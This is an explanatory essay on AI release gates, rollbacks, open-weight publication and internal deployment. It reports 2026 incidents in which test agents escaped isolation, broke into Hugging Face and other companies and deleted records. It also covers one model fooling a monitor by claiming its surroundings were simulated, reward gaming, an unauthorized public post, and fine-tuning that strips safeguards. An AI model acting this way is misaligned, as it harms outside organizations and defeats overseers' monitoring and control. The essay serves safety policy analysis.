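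Customers also have to prepare, because a shutdown can break the products they have built on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to allow emergency restrictions and to require backup systems, which might be an older model, ordinary software or people. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. A lab that withdraws a popular model may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

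OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had said they needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the older model's conversational style.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. On 29 January 2026, the company gave 15 days' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model by then, but that share of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,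 2026) reports that some users began building their own versions.

OpenAI could reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o in August because the withdrawal was not an emergency measure. But it had partly rolled back the same model in April for flattering people. A fault that makes a model more pleasant can also make users more attached to it, and so make it harder to withdraw.

### Weights that leave the lab

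All these responses require the lab to control every copy of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run them anywhere, and the lab can't disable the stolen copy the way it can reset a stolen password. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat the theft of weights as irreversible and suggest automatic defenses against it. They also describe a hypothetical case in which one company's weights leak and attackers use them to find ways past another company's filters. The second company has to withdraw its model, while the leaked one stays in circulation.

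Developers who publish weights give up the same control on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that they cannot carry out a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies after publication, or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. The Chinese lab Z.ai published its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by 2 September it had reached 94,403 downloads, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

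People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. A small number of harmful training examples can be enough to undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI. One team with the necessary skills can then publish the altered model for people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves.

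Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that large labs neglect. Irreversibility can be useful too, since nobody can take away a downloaded model the way OpenAI took away GPT-4o.

### The value of waiting

In a 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos distinguished two-way doors, which are decisions that can be reversed, from one-way doors, which can't. He wrote that a small group should make reversible decisions quickly, while irreversible ones call for slow and careful deliberation. His main complaint was that large companies use the slow process for everything and become timid. Canary releases and feature flags help a company make irreversible decisions reversible.

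The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone deciding whether to develop a wild area can wait and build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If they expect to learn more about the wilderness's value, they should require a higher expected benefit before building now, even if they aren't averse to risk. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping such a choice open.

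Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose publication brings 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and 70 units of harm if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10%. Three months of testing would reveal which is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe model to 8. The lab's options are worth:

- publish now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2
- test, then publish only if safe: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

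Waiting is much better than publishing now, even though publishing now looks worthwhile by itself. If the lab were releasing a hosted model that it could withdraw after only 5 units of harm, releasing immediately would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and testing for three months would be a mistake.

Waiting helps here because the lab learns something. If the tests couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and the lab published the model anyway, the expected value would be 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 70 = 0.2. A lab that wants to justify a delay should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, or what it or others will do with the time.

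### Testing before publication

In 2025, OpenAI put a gate before a release it could not undo, when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make the model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models had often reported instead how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests.

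The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles.

The altered model became considerably better at biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3, a hosted model, to be below its High threshold. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints.

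OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training. Outside experts had examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a fairly strong gate because OpenAI set a threshold in advance, tested what the model could be modified to do, and let outsiders criticize the method while there was still time to change it. But OpenAI itself made the decision, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data and tools were limited. A future attacker may have better ones, and by then OpenAI won't be able to withdraw the model.

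OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that people could already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added danger "marginal risk". At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with a model from DeepSeek. Two more capable Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and it found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance on them. The comparison became more favorable to gpt-oss because other companies had released models that they could not recall.

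Measuring marginal risk is reasonable, but Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases can add up and recommend considering absolute risk too. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 3 points more dangerous than the last, each can call its own contribution small even though the total rises by 30 points.

Open models may trail hosted ones by only six months to a year, according to an estimate cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If that gap holds, a downloadable model as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's Astra, announced in September 2026, could appear between March and September 2027.

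Z.ai faced a milder version of this problem with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai also started a public record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

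A delay like this can reduce harm even if the lab learns nothing about its model, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. Two weeks is short, though, because the projects on Z.ai's list had an average of nine flaws each, and users still have to install a repair after someone writes it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

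Tse and colleagues propose a general rule for this kind of release. A developer may publish weights if the risk stays acceptable even after someone has altered the model to cause harm. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of danger in biology or cyberattacks, the developer should suspend publication. If someone discovers only after publication that a model crosses a red line, limiting the harm falls largely to people other than the developer.

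### Whether to learn by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that forbids new technology until someone proves it safe will become less safe. People discover many dangers only by making small mistakes, and new technology provides wealth and knowledge that help them cope with the next surprise. He thought preventing harm in advance works best for dangers people understand well, and for other dangers he preferred resilience, the ability to recover and adapt.

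Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, apply a similar view to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new methods slowly. Society would then have time to notice problems and respond. They favor spreading defenses widely, for example by improving filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because everyone would then depend on those organizations not to fail.

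Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers can learn from mistakes with an AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, but will eventually build one that is strong enough. Their methods will then have to work the first time, in conditions they could not fully test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch.

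Both sides agree that people learn from small mistakes, but they disagree about whether people could still correct the first very large one. Narayanan and Kapoor think they could, because they expect people to keep control over how much power AI systems get. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to take power without permission and stop anyone from switching it off.

Successful rollbacks can't settle this, since they are all cases in which people kept control. The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence. Agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, but people stopped them and investigated afterward. A more informative test would be whether corrections that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, more capable one.

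Delay also has costs, and some of them are irreversible. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment, some patients may die while the lab is testing it. Defenders may miss a flaw that the model would have found, and a less careful company may release a similar model first. A delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from the disaster > cost of the delay.

If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the delay is justified only if it reduces the disaster's probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. Human extinction would be so much worse than a delay that this rule could justify almost any delay that reduced the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor have objected that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection is fair against waiting indefinitely, but weaker against a delay of a few weeks or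 months to run a particular test before an irreversible step.

Resilience also takes time to build. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold, and they call for more investment in protecting society from biological attacks and cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA synthesis companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. This check could reduce the harm from a model nobody can recall, but only if it is in place before someone uses the model to order such DNA.

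## Staff use as the first stage of a rollout

A rollback can't undo every kind of harm, so it makes sense to begin a release where a mistake would do little damage. Software firms often begin with their own employees, as Facebook did with its first canary. This works well for the online shop with the new delivery estimate. The shop has few employees, so few people see a fault, and a wrong delivery date does them little harm. They also report faults quickly, because they know how the page should look and whom to tell.

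A frontier lab that gives a new model to its staff can't count on any of these advantages.

### Few users, quick reports, little harm

A lab may have few employees, but each of them can run many agents at once. Suppose 2,000 employees each run ten agents, and each agent takes 500 actions a day, for a total of 10 million actions. If one action in 10 million did serious harm on average, the lab would have a 63% chance of at least one case on the first day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company's own use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring.

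Employees also can't report problems they don't see. Someone who opens a web page is looking at it, but an agent may work unattended for days, and the person who started it may read only its summary.

The possible harm is also much greater than a wrong date. The model employees use may be the company's most capable and have access to its code and internal systems. If it writes the lab's code, it could put a fault into the programs that train or monitor its successor. It may also lack safeguards that the public version has. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how readily a model would attack the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity exercise. The rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software.

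The main argument for assessing a model before employees use it is that a gate at public release protects people only from the released product. By then the model may have spent weeks inside the company with more access and fewer restrictions. Some models never reach that gate because the lab doesn't plan to release them.

### What companies required in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies in 2025 what they required before staff could use a model widely. xAI said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. It selected only one of the five safeguards on the institute's list, which was to log all model inputs and outputs and keep the records for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, said its formal requirements were looser than those for public release, but it reported using all five safeguards,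 including live monitoring.

OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework. The framework's rule for models in development applied only to models that had reached the Critical threshold or seemed likely to reach it. No model had reached it before Astra, so the rule apparently did not cover the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That model was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. The company was testing how well that model and several others could exploit security flaws. The models gained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's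 customer data was unaffected.

The models were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not yet understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed testing after dealing with a related security problem in early July. Agents began using Hugging Face credentials on about 10 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected its models to the break-in the next day, about eight weeks after the team first noticed the access.

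OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search in which Anthropic found the first three of its four break-ins. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

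| Model | What it reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data; it also deleted records | Anthropic's review, 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran its malicious software, then a security company's database | A software registry removed the program after about an hour; Anthropic's review found the rest, 24 July |
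| Internal research model | One company's online application | The model stopped when it realized the target was real; Anthropic's review, 24 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to outside organizations | Anthropic's later search, August |

The earliest of the first three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the fourth went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations affected by the July findings, and neither had detected anything.

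Anthropic had been monitoring its employees' coding agents, but for most tests it only checked a sample of the records afterward. OpenAI had also monitored most of its staff's coding agents, but not the July tests. Both companies were watching staff use more closely than testing, an earlier stage that turned out to be more dangerous. They probably did this because a test full of fictional companies looks harmless.

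Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Those that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. Those that read the records afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated those statements as true. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

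### Two pauses and a lawsuit

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that on 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

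Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it had also found that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in these safeguards adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

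The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's own monitors detected the access, according to EconoTimes. That is a clear improvement on July, when the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

Both companies now monitor more of what their models do in-house. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools once a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement no longer depends on the model reaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI also monitors all staff use that involves tools. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most of the agents its employees run.

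California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). In its complaint, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from state investigators.

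The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI admits that its monitors did not cover the tests and that early warnings should have led to a faster response, which supports part of the case. Its account doesn't settle whether the company knew the tests were unsafe or whether it obstructed the investigation.

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General’s Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Like a strong phase gate, their demand would put the burden of proof on the developer.

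### What staff use can teach

Supporters of internal deployment can reply that a lab has to try a model on somebody, and that staff use reveals things no test does. The best evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave a few employees a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had designed its tests around earlier models, which usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI saw behavior that its tests had missed, so it paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

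OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. Reviewers judged the ones they missed to be minor. After the company restored access, several weeks passed without a serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The staged rollout worked as it should, and discovering the same behavior after a public release would have been much worse.

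But staff use also had consequences outside the company. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model also posted them on a public website where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked idea was useful and hurt nobody, but OpenAI couldn't take it back.

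OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. Its monitored trial with employees had gone fairly well, but unmonitored tests had caused more serious harm.

Limiting a model to staff exposes fewer people to faults that affect its users, such as flattery or bad medical advice. But if the model is an agent that can reach other companies' systems, the number of people it could harm depends little on how many employees use it. Trying such a model on staff is sensible only after the lab has good evidence that it can contain, monitor and stop the model.

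### Where the first gate would have to stand

To protect people outside the lab, the first gate has to come before the model can act on anything that might be connected to a real system. In practice, that means before the first training run or test in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's review between research and staff use comes too late, because testing happens during the research stage. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before continuing a frontier training run would put a gate closer to the right point.

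Nobody can test the finished model at that point, because it doesn't exist yet. Reviewers can still examine the conditions in which the lab will train and test it:

- **Isolation.** Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check the isolation before every test. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
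- **Tasks.** Partners should confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible one often look elsewhere. When Anthropic checked its training tasks during a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults.
- **Monitoring and shutdown.** A lab can show which runs its monitors cover, along with the results of the staged escapes and timed drills that a safety case would use. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
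- **Earlier models.** The previous model's behavior gives some idea of what to expect from the next one.

OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that failed in July, so a good result on the first item isn't enough. Reviewers should assume the isolation might fail and ask whether the monitors and the shutdown system would still work. The assessors OpenAI has invited into the company could check this without relying on the training team's summary.

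Evidence from earlier models also goes out of date as training continues, so the lab has to repeat the review at set points during the run. It can save a copy of the model each time and return to it if something goes wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had learned to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy, changed the training tasks and resumed. A rollback at this stage loses little more than training time, as long as the model has not yet affected anything outside the lab.
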